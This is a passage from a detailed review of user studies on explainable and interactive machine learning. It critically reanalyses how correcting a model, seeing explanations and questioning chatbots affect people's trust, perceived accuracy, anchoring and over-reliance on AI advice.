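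This was not an independent replication, because two of the four groups came from the 2020 data: the people who only judged and expected no updates, and the people who corrected boxes and did expect them. Honeycutt and colleagues recruited new participants for the other two groups. The comparisons between correcting and judging, and between expecting updates and not expecting them, each have one old group and one new group on each side. A change in the pool of participants between the two rounds of recruitment should not have biased either comparison much. It could have distorted a test of whether correcting matters more to people who expect updates, because that test compares the two old groups with the two new ones.

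| Effect of correcting boxes on | 2020 (153 people) | 2026, first experiment (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | Not significant |
| Perceived accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | Not significant (p = 0.050) |
| Perceived change in accuracy | Not significant | More negative (p < 0.05) |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if correcting boxes had no effect. Correcting boxes no longer has a significant effect on the two measures it clearly affected in 2020, and its only significant effect is on the measure that showed none before.

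In the new experiment, the system's accuracy never changed, and Honeycutt and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on trust. They nevertheless write in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved, which describes the 2020 experiment.

The result for perceived accuracy is borderline. The paper reports it as not significant (p = 0.050), though the test statistic corresponds to a p of about 0.057. The p-value for perceived change is only just below 0.05. The evidence for the two effects is about equally strong, so treating only one as a finding would be a mistake.

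Finding no effect on trust doesn't refute the earlier result either. Even if correcting boxes really does reduce trust by as much as it did in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would detect the effect only about two times in three. Correcting obvious errors probably does give people a somewhat worse opinion of a system, but the new experiment weakens the case for this.

Telling people that the system would learn had no significant effect on any measure. This doesn't settle whether having a say matters, because many participants may not have been convinced that they had one. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, those who expected updates averaged 4.71 on a seven-point scale, not far above the neutral 4. Those who did believe the system was using their feedback saw it keep making as many errors as before. Having a say might have raised their trust while seeing their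 corrections apparently wasted lowered it, just as people trust a team leader less when the leader ignores their input.

### Correcting lists of words

The other two experiments replaced the photographs with passages from textbooks. A naive Bayes classifier, the same kind that sorted the hockey e-mails, labelled each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to the label. To introduce flaws, Honeycutt and colleagues trained it only on the first 70% of each book, so its vocabulary lacked words that appear only in later chapters, and reversed the values of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" so that these counted towards history. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages.

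One group gave no feedback they thought would reach the system. A second corrected wrong labels and rated how relevant the five words were. A third did the same and also edited the list to show which words should have mattered. The second and third groups waited 45 seconds between rounds and believed the classifier was learning from them, but it never changed.

In the second experiment of 2026, giving feedback had no significant effect on 144 online workers' trust, on how accurate they thought the classifier was, or on how relevant they found its words. All three groups thought the classifier became more accurate in each round, although its accuracy was constant. In the experiment with faces, people in every group thought accuracy declined.

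Everyone in the second experiment had read the passages in the same order, so the later ones might have made the classifier look better. The third experiment, with 94 computer science students, therefore varied the order of the rounds. Feedback again had no significant effect, and people still thought the classifier had improved between the first round and the last. But the round now accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in their estimates, down from 16.6%. The fixed order had probably caused part of the earlier rise, although the change from online workers to students may also explain some of the difference. The trust test also seems to include the ten students whom the researchers had excluded for inaccurate answers, since its degrees of freedom match 104 people instead of 94.

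### Is subjective feedback harmless?

Honeycutt and colleagues think the two tasks differed because one kind of feedback was objective and the other partly subjective. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it means fixing a faulty system's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. In support, the researchers cite a study in which people who could adjust how a recommender system weighted its sources found the same recommendations more relevant.

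However, none of the three new experiments found a significant effect of feedback on trust, with faces or with words. The contrast between the two tasks depends on the 2020 result and on the borderline findings about accuracy, and no test compared them directly.

The results for the group that corrected labels also count against this account. Every passage came from either a history book or a computer science book, so a wrong label was as objective an error as a missing face. If fixing objective errors lowers trust, this group should have trusted the classifier less than the group that gave no feedback, but there was no significant difference. A simpler explanation is effort, because with only two possible labels, correcting one takes hardly more work than saying that it is wrong.

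Effort could also explain why editing the words did not lower trust. In the face task, only the errors needed work, whereas in the text task people could edit the list for any passage, including those the classifier had labelled correctly. If right answers take as much work as wrong ones, the wrong ones should not stand out in memory, and the weight $m$ in the formula stays close to 1.

Other differences between the tasks could have mattered too:

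- The text task had 9 errors for people to remember, not 18.
- The online workers spent an average of about 25 seconds per passage, compared with about 7 seconds per photograph, so fixing an error added relatively less to the time they were already spending.
- Everyone in the text task saw highlighted words, which explain the classifier's answer, whereas a box around a face is the answer itself.

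Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations differed and that they never varied subjectivity within a single task. Separating the effects of explanations and feedback would take an experiment that gives some people only explanations and others only feedback.

Subjectivity doesn't explain the results of the forecasting experiments either. Honeycutt and colleagues count them among the studies in which control was a matter of preference, but each forecast was of a student's rank on a maths test, which has a single right answer. People still liked being able to adjust the forecasts, but they had no way of seeing which ones were wrong.

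The results therefore seem to fit a narrower rule: users lose trust in a system when they can see its errors and have to do extra work to fix them. The forecasters couldn't see the individual errors, and the people who corrected labels had almost no extra work. Only the people redrawing boxes met both conditions. Like the explanation about subjectivity, this rule was devised after the results were known, so it deserves the same suspicion.

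The opposite trends in perceived accuracy are even harder to attribute to subjective feedback. People who gave no feedback on the passages also thought the classifier was improving, so the feeling of teaching it can't be the reason. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. If so, they grew more confident in it while it still mislabelled one passage in five.

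A fairly simple experiment could separate effort from subjectivity. Everyone would read the same passages and see the same highlighted words, but one group would edit the list only when the label was wrong, and the other would edit it every time. The feedback would be equally subjective in both groups. If concentrating the work on errors lowers trust, only the first group should trust the classifier less.

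Letting some participants decide whether to correct anything would also help. Honeycutt and colleagues made feedback compulsory in all four experiments, but the forecasters could leave the model's numbers unchanged, and most everyday systems don't force users to fix mistakes. In 2020 Honeycutt and colleagues also suggested collecting feedback from ordinary behaviour, such as clicks on search results. Users would then correct the system without dwelling on its mistake, but the researchers have not tested whether this protects trust.

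## What happens when explanations and feedback are combined

Honeycutt and colleagues explained every label in their text experiments, so they couldn't test whether feedback changes trust in a classifier that gives no explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, finds that the effect of explanations on trust is unclear, but that interactivity improves trust, understanding and usability. These separate findings don't predict how people will respond to explanations and interactivity combined.

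### Why both have to vary

Suppose people rate their trust in a mail classifier from 1 to 7. With neither explanations nor feedback, the average is 4.0. Explanations alone lower it to 3.5, and feedback alone raises it to 4.5. If the two effects add up, people who get both will average 4.0 again. If they average 5.0 instead, explanations lower trust by half a point among people who can't give feedback but raise it by half a point among people who can.

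Statisticians call this an interaction, which has nothing to do with interactive systems. It means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is a difference between two differences:

$$I = (T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{feedback}}) - (T_{\text{explanation}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

In the example, $I$ is $(5.0 - 4.5) - (3.5 - 4.0)$, or 1.0. An experiment in which everyone can give feedback can measure only the first bracket, and one in which nobody can may measure only the second. Researchers could subtract one experiment's result from the other's, but the two experiments would usually also differ in their participants, task and trust questions.

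Interactions are also hard to detect. With $n$ people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between individuals, the standard error of $I$ is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The standard error of the average effect of explanations is half that, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. An experiment with 30 people per group will usually miss an interaction unless it is about as large as $\sigma$.

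### Two experiments with the sports e-mails

Smith-Renner and colleagues varied both explanations and feedback. Participants either saw the three highlighted words or didn't, and they gave the model labels (instance-level feedback), words (feature-level feedback) or no feedback. Each of the two experiments had 180 recruits, divided into six groups of about 30.

Every participant reviewed the same 20 e-mails. The first experiment used a weaker model, which labelled 15 of them correctly, and the second used a better one, which labelled 18 correctly. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether they would trust the model to sort their boss's sports e-mails.

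| Share who agreed that they would trust the model | No feedback | Instance-level | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.5% accurate, no explanation | 57% | 73% | 77% |
| 76.5% accurate, explanation | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| 94.4% accurate, no explanation | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| 94.4% accurate, explanation | 73% | 77% | 83% |

With the weaker model, explanations lowered trust (p < 0.001) and both kinds of feedback raised it (p = 0.015 for feedback overall). Explanations and feedback showed no sign of interacting (p = 0.863). In the table, typing in words added 20 percentage points among people without explanations and 15 among people with them. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate interaction, but the estimate is close to zero.

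Smith-Renner and colleagues expected explanations to frustrate people who could see the model's faults but not fix them. Explanations did increase frustration, and feedback reduced it. Frustration was most common among people who saw an explanation but couldn't give feedback. In that group, 73% said they would be frustrated, compared with 23% of those who typed in words and saw no explanation. But the two effects were again additive, with no significant interaction. The paper prints a p-value of 0.094 for the interaction, which looks borderline, but the test statistic of 0.06 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.94.

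The explanations probably lowered trust because they were bad. Of the words participants typed in, 77% were not among the model's top three. One person who saw explanations complained that the model often hadn't highlighted the best words, while one who didn't see them complained only that it made too many mistakes. Lower trust was therefore reasonable, though the ratings can't show whether it fell by the right amount.

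With the better model, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected trust on average (p = 0.159 and p = 0.078), but their interaction was significant (p = 0.004). Among people who saw no explanation, trust was 27 points lower for those asked for words than for those who weren't, while among people who saw an explanation it was 10 points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference between groups was that people who typed in words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback.

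Smith-Renner and colleagues describe this differently in their discussion, writing that asking for words without explanations reduced trust compared with asking for words with explanations. But that gap, between 63% and 83%, was not the significant one. They also recommend that designers ask for detailed feedback only if they explain the model, and explain the model only if they accept feedback. This is sensible advice for helping people improve a model, but the trust ratings don't quite support it. The group with the most trust in the weaker model gave feedback without seeing explanations, and the group with the most trust in the better model neither gave feedback nor saw explanations. A designer who cared only about trust ratings would leave explanations out for both models, which would hide a bad rule in the weaker one.

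Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that a request for three words lowers trust in a good model because people don't want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it. The request may also make people think the model can't identify which words matter, an impression that three sensible highlighted words would dispel. The experiment didn't test either idea.

The feedback also improved the better model much less. After the first experiment, the researchers fed each participant's answers into the weaker model, and its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with labels and 86.2% with words. The better model only went from 94.4% to 95.1% with labels and 95.8% with words, so participants who typed in 60 words for it would have raised its accuracy by 1.4 points. Explanations changed these gains by less than 0.2 points. People who taught the weaker model were therefore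 right to expect more improvement.

The comparison between the two models is less reliable than the results within each experiment, because Smith-Renner and colleagues recruited different people for each experiment and didn't test the difference between the two. The better model also had better explanations, so people may have been reacting to its explanations, its predictions or both.

### Expecting the model to correct itself

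Asking whether someone *would* trust a model is partly asking about the future, so Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the model to do next. They showed participants an e-mail that the weaker model had labelled incorrectly and asked how the model would label it now.

| Share who expected the right label this time | No feedback | Instance-level | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|
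| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

People who had given feedback believed the model was about to learn from it, so their optimism is unsurprising. But 53% of the 60 people who had given none also expected the model to correct its error. Some of them may have forgotten which of the 20 e-mails it had got wrong. However, on a separate question that didn't depend on memory, 47% of the 60 expected the model to do better on a new set of e-mails.

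Their comments help to explain this. Seventeen of the 60 thought that the model would learn from its mistakes, or something similar, such as that "these programs get better as they function". Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. The experiment itself may have caused some of the confusion. Everyone also told the researchers the right label for each e-mail, and a participant could easily have assumed that the model would see those answers too.

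Smith-Renner and colleagues predicted that explanations would make people more likely to expect a correction, since a person who can explain a mistake can usually learn from it. They found no significant effect. Among people who gave no feedback, 43% of those who saw explanations expected a correction, compared with 63% of those who didn't, but a gap of that size could well be due to chance.

The same belief might explain why people in Honeycutt and colleagues' text experiments thought an unchanging classifier was improving, even if they had given it no feedback. Someone who expects software to get better with use may see improvement that isn't there. The computer science students in the last of those experiments also rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the final round than in the first. That would fit this explanation, but it would fit equally well with Honeycutt and colleagues'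 suggestion that people came to accept the classifier's reasoning.

People who tolerate a model's errors because they expect it to improve will place too much trust in a model that doesn't change. Telling them its current accuracy wouldn't help, because they may already know it and be wrong only about how it will change. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend telling users what happens to their feedback and how accurate the model could become.

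### Explanations while a model is learning

In a 2022 overview, Teso and colleagues argue that explanations help people calibrate their trust by revealing a model's faults, especially in interactive settings, where users can watch the model change. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea with a model that actually learned from its users.

Thirty-six people taught a classifier to predict, from details such as age, occupation and marital status, whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. A third did ordinary active learning and a third did coactive learning. The rest saw predictions as in coactive learning, but with a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced each prediction, and rated that explanation.

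Each participant taught two versions of the model, in random order, and answered 20 queries for each. The early version started from two labelled examples and was 50–55% accurate. The late version had already learned from 200 simulated answers. After each version, participants rated eight statements about trusting it in use, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Active learning | Coactive learning | With explanations |
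|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in early model | 3.14 | 2.80 | 2.42 |
| Trust in late model | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Accuracy of early model after 20 queries | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy of late model after 20 queries | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

Trust rose with accuracy only in the group that saw explanations, and Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations help people calibrate their trust. People trusted the late model no more with explanations than in plain active learning, so the whole benefit came from people trusting the early model less. This is useful if it stops them from deploying a model too soon.

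But the evidence for it is thin. Each group had only 12 people. The interaction between explanations and the stage of the model is marked as significant in the paper at p = 0.050, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.056. Nobody can say what the right trust score is for a model with 64% accuracy, and participants never had to decide whether to use the model. They also knew they were teaching two versions with different starting performance, which encouraged them to compare the two. The study is modest evidence that explanations improve what Lee and See call the resolution of trust, but it doesn't show that anyone's trust was at the right level.

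Predictions alone didn't help, which supports Teso and Kersting's argument about active learners. People in the coactive group agreed with 58% of the early model's predictions and 56% of the late model's. Unlike the answers, the bar charts showed which features pushed the prediction up or down, and people noticed when these made no sense. One asked "how is divorce a positive thing".

All of Ghai and colleagues' participants gave feedback, so the study can't show whether feedback changes the effect of explanations. It does show that the effect varies with the quality of the model, as Smith-Renner and colleagues also found. Adding explanations to predictions lowered trust in Ghai and colleagues' early model by 0.38 points and raised trust in their late one by 0.28. Among Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants who corrected labels, explanations cut the share who trusted the weaker model from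 73% to 38%, while the share who trusted the better one went from 70% to 77%. The two studies used different tasks and trust scales, and only one used a model that was really learning. Both are small, but their agreement despite these differences makes them more convincing together than either would be alone.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well the model learned (p = 0.627). They were unlikely to, because the program, unlike CAIPI, trained only on the labels. Participants rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was correct (p < 0.01), so a learner could in principle use the ratings as extra evidence.

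People who saw explanations were also less satisfied with the task, averaging about 3.2 out of 5 compared with 4.1 in plain active learning. The difference between these two groups was significant, but the overall test across all three groups was not (p = 0.085). Ghai and colleagues suspect that explanations exposed the model's limitations. But satisfaction was just as low with the late model, whose limitations were less severe. The extra work of rating 20 explanations may have contributed.

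Participants also rated whether the model's performance was due more to the quality of their own input (1) or to the system's ability to learn (5). People in plain active learning answered 4.42, giving most of the credit to the system, while those who saw explanations answered about 3.3. Like the comments from Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants, these ratings suggest that many people believe a model improves on its own, and that seeing explanations weakens this belief.

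### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to move towards an answer they have already seen. It matters more when the model is learning, because the judgement becomes training data. Suppose a model is wrong about 40 of 100 cases, and a person working alone would label 30 of those 40 correctly. If seeing the model's answers persuades that person to accept six of the errors they would have corrected, the training set gains six wrong labels. Unlike random slips, which would partly cancel out, these labels all repeat mistakes the model was already making.

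Ghai and colleagues found signs of anchoring. In active learning, where people didn't see the model's prediction, their labels matched it 55% of the time with the early model and 48% with the late one. When people saw both predictions and explanations, their labels matched 63% and 60% of the time. The coactive group, which saw predictions without explanations, fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

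This anchoring did no measurable harm. People's labels were about equally accurate in all three groups, and the models learned equally well. But the queries were so hard that people were right only 54–59% of the time with the late model. When people are close to guessing, they lose little accuracy by relying on the model, but they could lose more on easier cases.

Feature-level feedback may also be open to anchoring. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, when participants saw explanations from the weaker model, 28% of the words they typed in matched the model's own top words, compared with 21% when they saw no explanations. For the better model, the figures were 52% and 40%. Copying a good word is harmless, and the models improved equally with or without explanations, but a copied word gives the model no new information.

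*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) examines a newer way of teaching a model, in which people revise the prompt, or instructions, they give to a language model. Twenty people, nearly all graduate students, used a spreadsheet tool to have GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. They read its ratings and revised their prompts at least four times, trying to make the ratings match their own judgement. At the end they rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of each prompt against those ratings.

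Accuracy improved by the end of the session for only 2 of the 8 people who saw the model's explanations, compared with 7 of the 12 who didn't. A difference this large would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The groups also weren't fully random, because two of the ten people assigned to see explanations turned them off, and the analysis counts them with the ten who were never offered any.

People who saw explanations also agreed more with one another in their final hand ratings. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the rest. He and colleagues think the explanations drew people's judgements of the tweets towards the model's output, although the exercise was meant to do the reverse. If so, this anchoring went deeper than the kind Ghai and colleagues found, because it changed the standard people later applied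 in their own ratings.

If explanations moved people's ratings towards the model's, that would also complicate the result for accuracy. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.3% in the group with explanations and rose from 51.0% to 53.5% in the other group. He and colleagues attributed the initial gap to chance, since everyone wrote their first prompt before seeing any explanations. But they scored those first prompts against ratings that people made at the end. If explanations had changed people's ratings by then, even the first prompt would look more accurate than it was. And if the gap was due to chance, we would expect it to shrink in later rounds anyway, as it did. So the study doesn't give much reason to think that explanations made people worse at writing prompts.

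People who saw explanations changed their labelling rules less from one round to the next (p = 0.031), and this difference in behaviour is harder to dismiss. Seeing a plausible reason for a rating may make users less inclined to overrule it. The participants could see explanations, make corrections that took effect and look at the results, so the study came closer to what Teso and Kersting had in mind than either of the earlier ones. Unfortunately, He and colleagues did not ask about trust. They found no significant differences in satisfaction or ease of use.

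### Feedback to the user instead of the model

"Feedback" can also mean telling the user the actual outcome. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) varied both this outcome feedback and explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors influenced the AI's estimates in general or for that couple, and some learned afterwards whether the couple had wanted a second date.

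The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Ahn and colleagues measure how far people move their estimates towards the AI's. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. They call this weight behavioural trust, though by Lee and See's definitions it is reliance. Outcome feedback increased it, explanations did not reliably do so, and the two did not interact. Each of the six groups had about 250 people, so finding no interaction is better evidence that there is none than it would be in Smith-Renner and colleagues' much smaller experiments.

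Relying more on the AI improved people's estimates only slightly. Outcome feedback made some people overshoot the AI's estimate (a weight above 1) and others move away from it (a weight below 0). People often moved away after they had taken the AI's advice and then learned that their own first estimate had been closer.

This kind of feedback never reaches the model, so the result isn't evidence about the effects of correcting one. But it may explain why explanations had more influence in some experiments than in others. Ghai and colleagues' participants never learned whether a particular prediction was correct, so the bar charts were one of the few signs of how good the model was. Explanations add less when people can see a model's track record directly.

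### Where the findings conflict

Feedback raised trust in Smith-Renner and colleagues' weaker model, but it lowered trust in Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 face detector and had no significant effect in their later experiments. Model quality can't explain this, because the weaker model's accuracy (75% of the e-mails) was close to the face detector's (80% on average).

The timing and wording of the questions are a more likely cause. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people who were still waiting for their feedback to take effect whether they would trust the model in future. Many were probably rating the better model they expected to get. Honeycutt and colleagues asked people whether the system "performs reliably" after two supposed updates, when they had seen how little their corrections had achieved. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who corrected the face detector trusted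 it less even when it improved. The effort of redrawing boxes may also have played a part.

Perceived accuracy might have helped to settle the matter, since it concerns the present model rather than the next one. Smith-Renner and colleagues measured it, but their paper contradicts itself about the result. They report that feature-level feedback made the weaker model seem less accurate, which would match the face experiment, but an earlier summary in the same paper gives the opposite result. A slightly higher share of people agreed that the model could tell the sports apart with feature-level feedback than with no feedback (93% against 87% without explanations, and 76% against 73% with them).

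The text experiments are easier to reconcile. All of Honeycutt and colleagues' readers saw explanations, so they should be compared with the people who saw explanations in Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments. Among those people, trust was 10 to 15 points higher for those who typed in words than for those who gave no feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues had about 30 to 50 people per group, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

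The drop in trust among people who typed in words for the better model is still unexplained. Honeycutt and colleagues' idea that correcting errors makes them memorable doesn't explain it, because these people did the same work for every e-mail and the model made only two mistakes. They also didn't have time to be disappointed by an update. The cause had to do with being asked to help a model that already seemed to be doing well. The evidence for the drop is a single comparison between two groups of 30.

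## Explanations that users can question

Most of the explanations in these experiments were fixed. People saw three highlighted words or a bar chart and had no way to find out about a fourth word. An interactive explanation lets them look further. It doesn't change the model, only what users know or think they know about it.

### Selecting, changing and asking

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies in which people tried interactive explanations. It sorts the techniques into three types by their role in how people come to understand something.

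A selective explanation lets the user choose what to look at, for example by switching from a chart of the most important features to a chart of how one feature affects the prediction. A mutable explanation lets the user change something and see how the result changes. The what-if slider for the word "stanley" works this way, as does *ReasonX* (2026), a tool in which users add and withdraw constraints. Someone who has just learned that a younger applicant would have got the loan could add the constraint that age stays the same and get a more useful answer. A dialogic explanation is a conversation, in which the user might ask why the model didn't choose "baseball" and then ask about the reply.

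The review found that interactive explanations seemed more useful to people and improved the joint performance of person and AI, but took longer. This makes the gain in performance harder to interpret, because people who spend longer on a case may decide better regardless of the explanation. Results conflicted on overconfidence and on cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. As a scoping review, it describes findings without pooling them, so it gives no average size for these effects.

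There was little evidence on conversational explanations in particular. Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2024) screened 1,339 publications for *Beyond One-Shot Explanations*, their review of dialogue-based explanation, and kept 14.

### The case for letting people ask

Supporters of interactive explanation note that different people need different explanations. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* uses the analogy of a teacher who explains physics differently depending on whether students know calculus. Sokol and Flach point out that a patient and a medical student need different explanations of the same disease. A designer can't know who will read an explanation, and one detailed enough for everybody would overwhelm most people. It therefore seems better to start with a simple explanation and let each user ask for what is missing.

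Miller's view that explanation is social supports letting users question explanations. As *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) summarises it, the explainer has to use the other person's mental model. The explainer learns about that model through conversation. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, 21 of 26 practitioners disliked how little current methods could tell them about subgroups, such as all patients over 50. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based xAI Systems*, expect dialogue to work better than dashboards because asking a question is more intuitive than finding the right chart.

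In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, people read fixed explanations of image classifiers and then discussed them with a human expert. The discussion improved their understanding and trust, and they got better at picking the most accurate classifier. But an expert can notice and correct misunderstandings without being asked, while software that only answers questions depends on users noticing the gaps in their own understanding.

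### Asking about a loan

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compares two ways of explaining an AI's predictions: a conversation and a dashboard. Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 features such as income and credit history. They made a first decision alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was correct for seven of the ten applicants.

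The five groups, of about 60 people each, differed in how they could look into the prediction. One group got no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five tabs, which showed:

- how much each feature counted towards this prediction
- how one feature affects predictions in general
- the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- a path through a decision tree
- a form for editing the applicant's details and seeing the new prediction

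Two groups got the same five explanations from a chatbot by clicking on preset questions. In one of these groups, the chatbot also steered the conversation towards the three features the participant had given as reasons for their first decision. The remaining group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot, which called up a suitable explanation and put it into words.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat, set questions | Chat, steered | Chat, GPT-4 |
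|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Right advice followed | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

He and colleagues don't print the two rows on advice followed, but they can be worked out from each group's accuracy $a$ and its rate of agreement with the AI, $g$. If the AI's accuracy is $p$, the share of wrong advice that people followed is

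$$w = \frac{g - a + (1 - p)}{2(1 - p)}$$

For the GPT-4 group, $a$ was 0.63 and $g$ was 0.89, so $w$ is $(0.89 - 0.63 + 0.3)/0.6$, or 93%. The published averages are rounded, so these figures could be off by a percentage point or two.

Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Even without explanations, people followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice (76% against 70%). With the GPT-4 chatbot, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. In every group with explanations, people were significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and the GPT-4 group was significantly less likely to do so than the dashboard group. The differences in final accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059).

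The chatbot with set questions did better than no explanations on one measure. When its users started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 60% of the time, compared with 35% for people without explanations. No other group differed significantly from the people without explanations on this measure.

He and colleagues found that people's ratings of how well they understood the system did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chatbots with set questions. On trust, explanations significantly raised scores only on the part of the questionnaire about how understandable and predictable the system was, and the chatbots did no better than the dashboard. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

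On a measure called "objective feature understanding", the GPT-4 group also scored significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. This measure compares the model's ranking of the features with the three that each participant said had most influenced their *own* decision. Someone who knew that the model relied on income but thought it shouldn't would get a low score. So the score reflects whether participants relied on the same features as the model more than whether they knew which features it relied on.

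The researchers also recruited the GPT-4 group later, outside their preregistered plan, so they did not assign people to it at random. The drop from 29% to 11% is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison needs to be repeated with random assignment.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that their participants over-relied on the AI because of the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's feeling that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices showed people how little they knew.

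Similarly, a user who has opened five charts about a model, or had every question about it answered politely, could easily feel that they know how it works and so see no reason to doubt it.

The loan experiment doesn't show an illusion of understanding, though. That would require measuring both perceived and actual understanding. He and colleagues asked people how well they thought they understood the model, but didn't have them explain it or predict what it would do with a new applicant.

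Participants who felt they understood the system better agreed with it more and were less likely to keep their own answer when it was right. Either an illusion of understanding or a general tendency to trust machines would produce this pattern. Participants with more of that tendency rated their understanding and trust higher and followed the AI more.

The GPT-4 group's results fit the theory especially poorly. If a false sense of understanding causes over-reliance, this group, which over-relied most, should have found the system easiest to understand. But its ratings on the trust questionnaire, including those for understandability, were if anything slightly lower than those of the other groups given explanations. Perhaps fluent text simply persuades people, or perhaps an hour of chatting tired them.

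### Questions that an explanation can't answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, came closer to measuring false understanding, although they tested people's understanding of the explanations rather than of the model. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an applicant for a higher credit card limit who had received a score of 31 from a neural network. The interviewees saw three kinds of explanation, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each, although no single explanation contained all four answers.

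People were mostly right about what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they seldom noticed and made up a reasonable-sounding rule instead. Xuan and colleagues call explanations "leaky" when reading them correctly depends on technical details they don't show.

One of the three was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the score for one applicant would change if a single feature varied and the others stayed the same:

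$$\text{ICE}_j(v) = f(x_1, \dots, x_{j-1},\, v,\, x_{j+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

All nine interviewees used these curves to work out which features had mattered most to the applicant's score. One chose the rate of on-time payments because it "has the steepest curve".

The feature with the steeper curve does not always have the larger effect on an applicant's score. Suppose the score goes up by 2 points for each percentage point of on-time payments and by 1 point for each year of credit history. An applicant has an exactly average payment rate but a credit history ten years shorter than average. SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among the features, would in this simple case multiply each feature's points per unit by its distance from the average. On-time payments therefore contributed $2 \times 0 = 0$ points and credit history contributed $1 \times (-10) = -10$, even though the curve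 for on-time payments is steeper.

Four interviewees made a similar mistake with SHAP's own chart. They took a negative contribution to mean that the feature should go up, which would be bad advice for a feature such as the number of missed payments.

The researchers then showed the interviewees all three explanations together on a dashboard, which included the information they had been missing. This didn't reliably help. People tended to settle on the explanation they liked best and either ignore the others or use them to confirm what they already believed. Next, the interviewees questioned a chatbot that replied with whichever explanation suited the question, but many of the misreadings persisted. One person had just read the right explanation and still preferred to get the information from the ICE curves. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they reveal a weakness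 in the case for letting people ask questions. People who believe they already have the answer have no reason to ask for it, and a correct reply to a different question won't tell them that they misread the first chart.

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that works out what the user wants to know and checks this against a list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and then brings up an explanation that can.

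In an online experiment, 316 people studied either SHAP charts or ICE curves for two sample applicants. A third had no chatbot, a third had a version that only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a third had the full version. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. The right answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

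| Share of unanswerable questions that people recognised | No chatbot | Points out limits only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the full version of the chatbot, scores on the four answerable questions rose by 12.8 points for SHAP and 13.4 for ICE, so people seem to have learned how to read the charts. The chatbot keeps telling people that they can't draw a conclusion, but if this had only taught them to tick "cannot tell", these scores should have fallen.

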